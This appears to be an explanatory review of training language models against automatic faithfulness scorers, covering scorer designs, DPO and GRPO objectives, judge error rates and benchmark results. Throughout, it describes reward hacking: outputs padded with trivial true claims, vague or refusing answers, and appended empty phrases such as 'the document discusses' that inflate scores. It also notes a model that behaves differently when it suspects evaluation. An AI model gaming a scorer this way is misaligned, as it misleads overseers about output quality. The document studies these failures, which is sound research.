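# Training language models against automatic faithfulness scorers: whether it reduces hallucination, and how models exploit the scorer

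## What a faithfulness scorer is and how a model is tuned against one

When a large language model summarises a report, answers a question about a contract or drafts a reply from search results, its text sometimes contains a statement that the source documents don't support. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. A faithfulness scorer is a program, usually another language model, that compares a text with its source documents and outputs a number for how much of the text the documents support. Researchers first built these scorers to measure hallucination, and several groups have since used them in training too. They tune a model so that its answers score higher, hoping that it will hallucinate less, but its scores can also rise for other reasons.

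### Faithfulness and factuality

A model's text is faithful to the extent that the documents given to the model support it, and factual to the extent that it is true, whether or not those documents support it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) drew this distinction in a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and a model's summary placed the election in 2016. The year is correct, but the article never mentions it, so this detail is factual but unfaithful.

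A true statement can also count as a hallucination. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summarisation errors, gives the hypothetical example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is a hallucination by the faithfulness standard because it contradicts the passage, while a summary that repeats the false claim is faithful.

Maynez and colleagues had people check summaries, and more than 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. A rule against unsupported statements would therefore rarely have penalized a true one. Models pretrained on large text collections had the highest share of true additions, which suggests that such a rule would penalize true statements more often as models learn more facts.

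The choice of standard can change the marks a great deal. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states both standards as rules. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference text doesn't support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it counts as hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference text or is specific and false. A human annotator applied the factual-correctness rule to 900 answers to general questions, and language models then marked the same answers. Among the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-5.4 flagged 110 that the annotator had passed when given a faithfulness prompt, but only 20 when given a factual-correctness prompt. The references were very short, so an answer could easily add true claims that they didn't support. Still, a few lines of instructions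 determined which property the judge measured, and in training they would determine which property the reward favours.

### Three kinds of scorer

The simplest kind is the entailment classifier. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely it is that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. When it is used to score faithfulness, the source is the premise and the model's text is the hypothesis. Many such classifiers were trained on pairs of single sentences and perform poorly on whole documents. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a workaround that compares each sentence of the output with every sentence of the source, keeps the highest entailment score for each output sentence, and averages those scores.

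score = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ N(xⱼ, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the output sentences, the xⱼ are the source sentences, and N is the classifier's entailment score. An output sentence that combines information from two source sentences can score poorly under this formula, because neither source sentence entails it alone.

A small trained checker also takes a document and a claim and outputs a number, but its developers train it on examples made for the job. In *MiniCheck* (2024), GPT-3.5 splits a claim written by a person into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when read together, and then a document containing all of these sentences. The document and the claim form a supported example. Leaving out one sentence and rewriting the document usually produces an unsupported example that looks almost the same. The training set has about 35,000 examples, 14,000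 of them synthetic. The best checker has 770 million parameters. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as supported, and it matched GPT-4's accuracy on the paper's benchmark at one four-hundredth of the cost.

The cost of each check matters because one answer needs many checks. *MiniCheck* reports that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate claims, so checking each claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls.

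The remaining option is to prompt a general language model, with no special training, to do the checking claim by claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the procedure that many later scorers follow:

1. A language model splits the answer into short statements that each carry one piece of information. This step is claim splitting.
2. A search step finds the passages of the source most relevant to each statement.
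3. A language model reads the statement with those passages and outputs whether they support it.
4. The program counts the results.

Splitting matters because sentences mix good and bad information. In Min and colleagues' data, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences combined supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on such a sentence would have been wrong about part of it. The resulting score is precision:

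precision = supported claims / all claims

Min and colleagues had people check ChatGPT's biographies against Wikipedia, and the biographies scored 58%. Using Wikipedia as the source makes the score close to a measure of factuality. With a contract or a patient's file as the source, the same procedure measures faithfulness. Every claim has equal weight, so an invented diagnosis lowers the score no more than an invented room number does.

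### The proposal and the objection

Maynez and colleagues suggested in 2020 that such a score could be used as the reward, the number that training tries to raise. They had found that entailment scores tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than measures of word overlap did. Part of the appeal is that a model trained the usual way, on example answers, picks up the faults of its examples. Li and colleagues cite a count in which 76.9% of the reference summaries in the BBC dataset, all written by journalists, contained something the article did not support. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) point out in *LongReward* that for very long documents, most example answers come from language models and may contain fabrications of their own.

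The other reason is cost. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people check machine-written summaries of 26 recent novels, which averaged 121,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The annotators had already read the books for pleasure, but checking five summaries of one book still took about 11 hours and cost $200, or $40 a summary. At that price, checking ten sampled answers for each of 10,000 long documents would cost $4 million, and a developer might want to repeat the checks for every new model. An automatic scorer can rank the same answers for a small fraction of the money. The proposal rests on the assumption that checking one short claim against a passage is easier than writing a long faithful answer. If so, a scorer no more capable than the policy (the model being trained) can still provide a useful signal.

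The objection is that the score is only a proxy. Developers want answers that are faithful and useful, and the training run raises the scorer's number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the difference as a gap. In slightly simplified notation:

Δ(x, y) = R(x, y) − S(x, y)

R is the true value of answer y to prompt x, and S is the proxy reward. Every scorer makes errors, so S differs from R on some answers. When people use a scorer only for measurement, they don't select texts for their scores. Training, however, reinforces the sampled answers with the highest scores, which include both answers that deserve their scores and answers that the scorer overrates. Repeated selection moves the policy toward kinds of text that were rare in the scorer's own training data, where its scores are least reliable.

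This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Researchers use the term reward hacking when the proxy rises while the thing it stands for gets worse. Scorer exploitation is the form it takes here, and the model doesn't have to intend it. It can happen even when the scorer is given good evidence. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems with a larger Qwen model as the judge. In one run, the small model's true score collapsed even though the judge had the correct answer in its prompt.

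A scorer can also judge every claim correctly and still make a poor training target, because precision leaves out much of what readers want. Copying sentences from the source raises precision, and Min and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model may also score higher by declining to answer or stating fewer facts.

Training against a scorer may still work despite this objection. Wang and colleagues accept that high scores accompany real quality early in training but stop doing so under stronger optimisation. Experiments are needed to measure how much real improvement a particular scorer yields before that point.

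### The KL penalty

Many tuning methods try to delay the separation by keeping the policy close to where it began. They do this with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. Write π for the policy and π₀ for a frozen copy of the model it started as. Training then maximises the average reward minus a deduction for drift:

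average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the policy's own answers, and β sets how heavily drift from π₀ is penalized. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is used because a learned reward is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and because without it a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

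The teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models left it out for tasks where fixed rules check the answer, because it slows training and may not improve the result. Ackermann and colleagues, who cite both teams, warn that leaving it out risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a model, as it does with nearly all faithfulness scorers.

### Offline tuning with DPO

Offline tuning collects all its answers before training begins. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the starting model writes ten answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a reward that averages a faithfulness score with three other scores. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards become a pair, and the other eight are discarded. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on these pairs.

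Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the penalised objective above. That objective has an exact solution, and they showed that one can rearrange it into a loss on pairs, with no separate reward model and no new sampling during training:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here y⁺ is the better answer of a pair, y⁻ is the worse one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the better answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the worse answer. Lowering the loss widens the difference between the two logarithms. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get more weight.

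This loss depends only on which answer scored higher, so a win by 1.00 to 0.99 counts as much as a win by 1.00 to 0.20. If a small scoring error reverses the order of two close answers, the resulting wrong preference counts as much as any other. Pairing the best of ten answers with the worst makes such close scores rarer. *TrueBrief* (2026) used the method to train small models for faithful summarisation, and found that one rejected answer per chosen answer worked better than several.

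### Online tuning with GRPO

Online tuning draws fresh answers from the policy as it changes. The usual method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each prompt the current policy writes a group of answers, 64 of them in that work, and the scorer gives each a reward r. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

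Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / sd(r₁, …, rₙ)

A positive advantage makes every token of the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes every token less likely. The full objective, averaged over tokens and answers, is:

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The ratio ρ compares a token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that generated the answer. Clipping removes any gain from moving ρ more than ε away from 1 in the favoured direction, which keeps each update small. The last term is the KL penalty.

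Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose answers score nearly alike, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If the faithfulness scorer is noisy, meaningless score differences can therefore cause large updates.

*DeepSeekMath* also compared online and offline sampling, using a simpler training method on mathematics problems. The two performed about equally well at first, but online sampling did clearly better once the policy had moved away from the starting model. With a fallible scorer, online sampling is also a risk, because the scorer has to judge text that looks less and less like what its developers tested it on, and any trick that raises the score in one round turns up more often in the next. Online work on faithfulness is more recent. For instance, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewards small models for faithful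 reasoning steps as well as correct answers.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model what a long inspection report found about a bridge. Answer A makes ten claims about cracks, dates and repairs, and the report supports eight of them, so its precision is 8/10 = 0.8. Answer B makes only one claim, that the report describes an inspection of the bridge, so its precision is 1/1 = 1.0. Both scores are correct, but most readers would still prefer A, with its two errors marked, to an answer that tells them nothing they didn't already know.

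Under DPO, B becomes y⁺ and A becomes y⁻. At the first step the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making B more likely relative to A. The loss does not take A's eight correct claims into account.

Under GRPO with only these two answers, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so B has an advantage of +1 and A has −1. Adding two more answers that each get six claims out of ten right lowers the mean to 0.75 and raises the standard deviation to about 0.17. B's advantage becomes +1.5, A's becomes +0.3, and the new answers get −0.9 each. GRPO now reinforces A slightly and B five times as strongly. DPO, using the best and worst of the four, would pair B with one of the new answers and leave A out.

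The KL penalty limits how far tuning shifts the model toward higher-scoring answers. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model writes B 10% of the time. The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. B's share rises to 12% with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.1 and 94% with β = 0.04.

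## How hallucination is measured and how often the scorers err

The one-claim answer about the bridge scored 1.0 because precision considers only the claims an answer makes. Researchers who report a fall in hallucination have usually counted claims this way or asked a judge model to assess the whole answer. Both methods make errors, and training can make those errors more frequent.

### Three ways of counting claims

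Many studies of long answers use one of three scorers. The oldest is FActScore, which Min and colleagues designed for biographies. Wei and colleagues published SAFE in 2024 to cover other subjects, and later that year Song, Kim and Iyyer proposed VERISCORE to replace both.

| Scorer | Claims it counts | Evidence | Allowance for missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Every short statement in the answer | Wikipedia passages | None |
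| SAFE | Statements that pass a relevance check | Google Search | A target number of supported claims |
| VeriScore | Only statements that evidence could confirm or refute | Google Search | A target equal to the median claim count |

FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. In Min and colleagues' sample, ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies. Its precision was 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the most obscure, so declining to write about the obscure ones would raise its average. The human annotators could also mark a claim as irrelevant, which counted against the answer. The automatic version only classifies claims as true or false, so a true but irrelevant claim counts for the answer.

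Min and colleagues report that their automatic scorer comes within 2 percentage points of the human score, but only if the right variant is chosen for each model. One variant combined a small Llama model with a second check and counted a claim as supported only if both agreed. It was within 2 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but 10 points too low for PerplexityAI, a search-based system. Another variant, which used ChatGPT as the checker, came close to the human score for PerplexityAI but gave ChatGPT's own biographies 65%, compared with 58% from human raters.

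ChatGPT was still the better judge of single claims. Most of its mistakes were passing unsupported claims, while the Llama variant's mistakes roughly cancelled out between passing unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones. This is fine for ranking models by their average scores, but it doesn't help in training, where each answer gets its own score.

SAFE reuses FActScore's prompt for splitting text into claims, then adds a step to replace pronouns and vague references and another to drop irrelevant claims. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced annotators 72% of the time and was found correct in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. If that sample is representative, the annotators were wrong about roughly a fifth of all claims and SAFE about 7%, not counting any errors they shared.

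Song and colleagues point out that this test used only FActScore's biographies. On other kinds of text, they found that SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim. It also split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the last two claims were false, the sentence would still score 50%.

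VeriScore ignores advice, opinion and fiction. Its extractor reads each sentence with its neighbours, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate step. Annotators preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons, but Song and colleagues had asked them to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore's extractor was designed to leave out.

Each claim then becomes a search query, and a language model reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. When people judged 320 claims this way, they found 55% supported and under 3% contradicted, and they couldn't settle the rest from the search results. VeriScore groups contradicted and unsettled claims together as "unsupported", so by these labels about 94% of the claims in that category had not been shown to be false. A policy trained on this count would be rewarded for claims that search snippets readily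 confirm, so it might avoid obscure truths as well as falsehoods.

### Why none of them measures recall well

Recall is the share of required facts that an answer includes. Min and colleagues describe a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she came to the throne after stating that she was excluded from the succession. They left recall to later work and recommended reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts per answer alongside the score.

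SAFE and VeriScore approximate recall with a target, K. If an answer makes N claims and the evidence supports S of them, then:

P = S / N

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

The final score is zero if S is zero. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims the tested models make in the same subject area.

Suppose K is 8 for the bridge report. Answer A, with eight supported claims out of ten, has P = 0.8 and R = 1, so it scores 0.89. Answer B, with its single safe claim, has P = 1 and R = 0.125, so it scores 0.22. The formula therefore ranks A above B, whereas precision alone ranks B first. But an answer C that gives eight trivial details, such as the report's page count and the name of its printer, scores a perfect 1.0. Adding ten supported but trivial claims to answer A would also raise its score to 0.95, with 18 claims supported out of 20, even though both of its errors would remain.

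K is only a number of facts and does not specify which ones. It also depends on which models the researchers tested, since more verbose models raise the median. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from a group at Meta that also used VeriScore as a training reward, instead reports the number of supported claims and measures helpfulness separately. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, now with GPT-5 as the checker, and labels R "helpfulness", so Answer C would get full marks for helpfulness.

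Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, replace the target with a list of reference facts. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts the facts in them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the listed facts.

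Their results show that the number of claims is a poor indicator of coverage. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B both wrote a little over five claims for each reference fact, but GPT-4o-mini covered 43% of the reference facts and Qwen 35%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about eight claims per reference fact but covered only 44%, and it had the lowest precision of the six models.

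Precision on biographies was between 6% and 14%, far below the 58% that people gave ChatGPT in 2023. These absolute figures should be read with caution, because the evidence for each biography yielded only about 11 reference facts on average. Many of the "unsupported" claims were probably true but not covered by the retrieved passages. This problem is smaller when the task is faithfulness to a given document, because the document provides the complete set of facts. A model still has to judge which of those facts matter, and a policy could learn to exploit that judgement too.

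### FACTS Grounding

The most thorough public benchmark for faithfulness to a supplied document is Google's FACTS Grounding, in which each response is judged as a whole (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). It has 1,719 prompts, 859 of them private. People wrote requests about web documents on finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, and each prompt instructs the model to use only the document. Jacovi and colleagues removed requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning.

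The benchmark's documents run up to 32,000 tokens but average 2,500, which is under 2,000 words, so a person could read most of them in a few minutes. The novels in Kim and colleagues' study were almost fifty times as long, and automatic scoring is most attractive at that length.

A judge model passes a response only if the prompt supports every claim in it that needs support. Jacovi and colleagues used three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because models tend to score their own responses higher, by 3.2 percentage points on average in this study. The final score is the average of the three judges' pass rates.

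The choice of judge mattered much more for some models. On the private prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 75% of the responses from OpenAI's o1-mini, while GPT-4o passed 51% of them.

A strict rule against unsupported claims rewards vagueness. In one of the benchmark's examples, the user asks for a summary of the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports that sentence, but the sentence gives none of the reasons. To catch such cases, the judges also perform an eligibility check, deciding whether the response adequately addresses the request. If all three consider it inadequate, it counts as inaccurate however faithful it is.

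The check for inadequate responses lowered scores by 1 to 5 points. Jacovi and colleagues tested its three judges on 450 human-labelled responses. The judges' error rates can be read in more than one way, but on the reading that fits such small deductions, they missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the inadequate responses. A response loses its marks only if all three judges agree, so the combined check can catch at most about one inadequate response in five, the share caught by the least sensitive judge. If a developer added this check to a reward, it would stop only the most blatant vagueness.

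### The judges' error rates

Jacovi and colleagues also compared the judges' faithfulness verdicts with human labels on 402 responses. With the best of seven prompts for each judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about 45% of the unfaithful responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro 56% and GPT-4o 32%. The published rates imply that the set contained only about 62 unfaithful responses, so each figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

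The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the model. When asked only whether the response was accurate, GPT-4o passed 94% of the unfaithful responses. It passed 32% when the prompt made it label every sentence and quote supporting text. When it also had to double-check its labels, it passed 18% but rejected 39% of the faithful responses.

All three judges date from 2024. In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (*The FACTS Leaderboard*) kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the judging instructions. They tested the old and new judges on a new set of 320 labelled responses, about 68 of them unfaithful. The table's rates for this second test are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

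| Judge | Test | Unfaithful responses passed | Faithful responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | First | 32% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Second | 72% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Second | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Second | 71% | 12% |
| GPT-5, old instructions | Second | 72% | 7% |
| GPT-5, new instructions | Second | 32% | 27% |
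| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | Second | 51% | 17% |

GPT-4o's rate of false passes more than doubled between the two tests. The second set may have contained subtler errors, and the prompts may have differed slightly, but in either case a judge's error rate on one body of text can't be assumed to hold for another. With the old instructions, the newer GPT-5 passed as many unfaithful responses as GPT-4o did. The new instructions cut its false passes from 72% to 32%, but it then rejected more than a quarter of the faithful responses.

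These rates determine what a score can show. Let p be the true share of faithful responses, a the share of unfaithful responses that the judges pass, and b the share of faithful responses that they reject. Then:

measured score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

On average, the two current judges pass about 42% of unfaithful outputs (a) and reject about 22% of faithful ones (b). A model that was always faithful would therefore score about 78%, and one that never was would score about 42%. A real improvement of ten percentage points in faithfulness raises the score by less than four points.

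Suppose a model is faithful in 75% of its responses, which gives it a score of 69%. Training then leaves p unchanged but shifts the unfaithful responses toward the kinds that the judges miss, so that a, the share of unfaithful responses they pass, rises to 0.70. The score rises to 76%. If a had stayed the same, the model would have had to be faithful in 94% of its responses to get that score. An a of 0.70 is plausible, since GPT-4o had about that value on the second test.

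Cheng and colleagues scored 15 models this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on grounding with 74%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at 69% to 70%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62%, OpenAI's o3 36% and o4-mini 29%. The o3 and o4-mini scores are below the 42% floor, so either the judges' error rates differ between models or the eligibility check disqualified a great many of those two models' responses. The top four models all come from the same two families as the judges.

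The benchmark is still running. Google DeepMind (2025) handed it to the data-science platform Kaggle, which holds the private prompts and tests the models. In March 2026, Doroshenko reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the suite's search and memory rankings, but neither ranking measures faithfulness to a supplied document.

The part of the suite that uses questions about images handles completeness more carefully than the eligibility check does. People list the essential facts for each question, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 was better at avoiding contradictions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at covering the facts. Measuring precision alone would miss this difference. Writing the lists, however, takes human work that automatic scorers are supposed to avoid.

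Judges look considerably better when they check one claim at a time. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on 12 sets of labelled claims using macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies supported and unsupported claims. GPT-4o scored 76 and GPT-5.2 scored 86. The paper's own trained checker, also called FaithLens, has 8 billion parameters and scored 86 at less than a hundredth of GPT-5.2's cost. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which was described in the previous section and which one group later used as a reward, scored 81. The current FACTS judges, which check whole responses, have a macro-F1 of only 65.

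The two tests use different texts, but part of the gap would remain even if they used the same ones. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one claim in about a third of faithful responses that contain 20 claims.

### Scores that rise on empty phrases

A scorer's error rate on ordinary text doesn't show how it behaves on text written to score well. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this on six scorers: one based on question answering, the entailment scorer SummaC-Conv, the trained checkers UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini prompted for a rating.

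They first trained a small classifier to predict human faithfulness labels from surface features, such as how many words a summary shares with its source. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confident and correct, and as hard if it was confident and wrong, since the surface features then suggest the wrong label. All six scorers did worse on the hard summaries, and the older ones did much worse.

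Some of that drop may come from bad labels, since a good classifier tends to be confident on mislabelled summaries and is then scored as wrong. Si and colleagues cite a count in which 6.6% of examples in two claim-checking benchmarks were mislabelled, and Ramprasad and Wallace used one of those benchmarks.

Their next test avoids the difficulty by comparing versions of the same summary. People had corrected the errors in a set of unfaithful summaries, and GPT-4 had reworded the summaries without changing their meaning. A good scorer should give the corrected versions higher scores and the reworded versions the same scores. GPT-4o-mini came closest to this. MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered their scores when a sentence expressed the same meaning with a negation. For most of the scorers, adding a random sentence from the source to an uncorrected summary raised the score about as much as correcting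 the summary did, or more. Some increase is reasonable because the added sentence is faithful and raises precision, but the original error remains, and copying a sentence is much easier than correcting an error.

Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for phrases that raise scores without adding content. They took the summaries that each scorer ranked in its top fifth, found the word pairs most typical of them, and built the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence claiming that the summary agrees with the document. Without any summary, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending them to real summaries added 0.1 to 0.15, comparable to the gain from correcting the summaries' errors. The gains were often larger than the difference in score between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those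 by much smaller ones.

In the most striking case, MiniCheck's score for the statement that water exhibits "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when the meaningless three-word phrase was added after it. Ramprasad and Wallace say they chose this example for effect. The higher score is still just below 0.5, where MiniCheck starts to count a claim as supported, so a developer who used only the yes-or-no verdict would have seen no change. If the developer had used the raw score as a reward, the phrase would have raised that reward by almost half of its full range.

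GPT-4o-mini hardly reacted to the phrases, but it was weakened by relying on its own knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false claims, along with a faithful summary that repeated the article's false claim and an unfaithful one that stated the truth. GPT-4o-mini preferred the unfaithful summary in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate, and the gap between its scores for faithful and unfaithful summaries narrowed. These rates are low, but the errors matter in practice because a reader needs the judge to follow the document when a contract has unusual terms or a patient record departs from the textbook.

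How a scorer handles unusual text, such as a summary ending with "the document discusses", matters more when the scorer is a reward than when it only measures ordinary summaries. Training selects for high-scoring text on every batch, and the search for high-scoring word pairs was a crude version of that selection. For a scorer used only for measurement, it is somewhat reasonable to object that no normal summary ends this way and that the scorer shouldn't have to handle text so unlike its training data. Ramprasad and Wallace answer that developers present these scorers as suitable for any pair of document and summary.

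Still, Ramprasad and Wallace did not train a model, so their study shows that the scorers have exploitable errors but not whether a policy would learn to use them. Training can only reinforce phrases that the policy sometimes produces, and a KL penalty discourages strange endings. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current judges may make more or fewer of these errors.

### Hallucination figures from laboratories and leaderboards

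The figures AI companies publish mostly concern factuality, and their graders differ. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's late-2025 system card for GPT-5.2 reports that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. A grading model with web access checked answers to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

Changing only the unit of counting makes a sevenfold difference to how reliable the model appears. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The model's rate of incorrect claims is nearly 50% lower than GPT-5.1's 1.5%, but about 25% lower than the original GPT-5's 1.1%.

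Other tests ask short questions without any documents, and their results depend heavily on how refusals are treated. In the FACTS suite's test of memorised knowledge, o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13% of the time and o3 only 2%, so GPT-5 was right more often on the questions each attempted, by 64% to 58%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a more extreme case. On a set of hard multilingual questions, the model was wrong on only 12%, the lowest rate in the comparison, but it answered "unsure" to 55% and got about a third right.

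A model can also lead on knowledge and do poorly on hallucination. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but 15th for its non-hallucination rate on the same test. That rate depends on how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than admitting ignorance, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. If one model gets 70 of 100 questions right, another gets 30 right, and each gives 25 wrong answers, they mislead users equally often. But the first model gave wrong answers to 83% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 36% for the second.

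Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. According to the same assessment, Sonnet 5 is much more likely than earlier models to say that it may be under evaluation. A model may be more careful when it recognises a test, which makes improvements on tests harder to interpret.

Fewer public rankings measure faithfulness to documents. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish their benchmark from the company Vectara's leaderboard, which covers only summarisation. They also think that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can make a model more factual but may make its output less creative and novel, qualities that developers optimise at the same stage.

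A benchmark is most informative about training against a scorer when its grader had no part in the reward. Keeping the FACTS prompts private prevents developers from training on the test questions, but they can still train against the same judges on other documents, since Jacovi and colleagues published the judges' names and grading prompts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, partly separates the grader from the reward by running VeriScore with a small Llama model during training and with GPT-4o for the final evaluation. The stronger model can catch false claims that the weaker one passed, but both apply the same counting rules, so an answer padded with trivial true claims would score well with either.

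## The first experiments: entailment rewards and preference pairs ranked by correct claims

In 2023 a team mostly from Google rewarded a summarisation model whenever an entailment classifier accepted its summary, and a team led from Stanford used FActScore to choose the preferred biography in each pair. A year later, researchers from Meta and two universities tried to add a factuality score to the general tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. All three groups reported gains, and the first two had people check some of the results. The models they used are now out of date.

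### Summaries rewarded for entailment

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, worked with XSum, the BBC dataset that Maynez and colleagues had studied. Each example pairs an article with its own opening sentence, which serves as the summary. They first trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model, on these examples in the usual way. Then the model wrote its own summaries, a classifier of the same size scored them, and online reinforcement learning updated the model for 20,000 steps. This second stage needed no reference summaries. The reward for summary y of article x was:

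r(x, y) = (1 − α) · log P(entailed | x, y) + α · log[ π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ]

P is the classifier's probability that the article entails the summary. As before, π is the policy and π₀ is its frozen starting copy. The second term is the KL penalty, and its weight is equivalent to β = α/(1 − α) in the first section's formula. One version of the model used α = 0.1, a weak penalty equivalent to β = 0.11. The other used α = 0.2, equivalent to β = 0.25, and also sampled less varied summaries during training, so the two versions differ in more than the penalty.

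The logarithm penalizes clear failures heavily. Raising P from 0.01 to 0.5 adds 3.9 to the logarithm, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only 0.7.

As a simpler alternative, Roit and colleagues used the same classifier to filter the training examples, dropping the 40% whose summaries it rejected. Raters then judged each model's summaries of 100 test articles, with three raters per summary. They had instructions to answer "no" for any slight deviation from the article.

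| Version | Scorer accepts | Raters find fully supported | Raters find main idea captured | Raters find concise | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Filtered examples | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, strong penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weak penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

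With the weak penalty, the scorer's pass rate rose by 31 percentage points and the raters' by 29, so the improvement was real and almost as large as the scorer measured. But the scorer's pass rate was still far too high as an estimate of how often the summaries were faithful. The scorer passed 95% of the model's summaries, and the raters passed only 57%.

Training removed most of the errors that the scorer could detect but left the number it missed about the same. Before training, the raters rejected 72.7% of summaries and the scorer rejected 36.1%. Even if all of the scorer's rejections were correct, at least 36.6% of the summaries contained errors that it missed. After training, the raters rejected 43.4% and the scorer 5.3%, so the scorer missed errors in at least 38.1%. Among the summaries that raters rejected, the share that the scorer passed therefore rose from at least 50% to at least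 88%. More training against the same scorer could have gained little, because it now rejected only 5% of the summaries.

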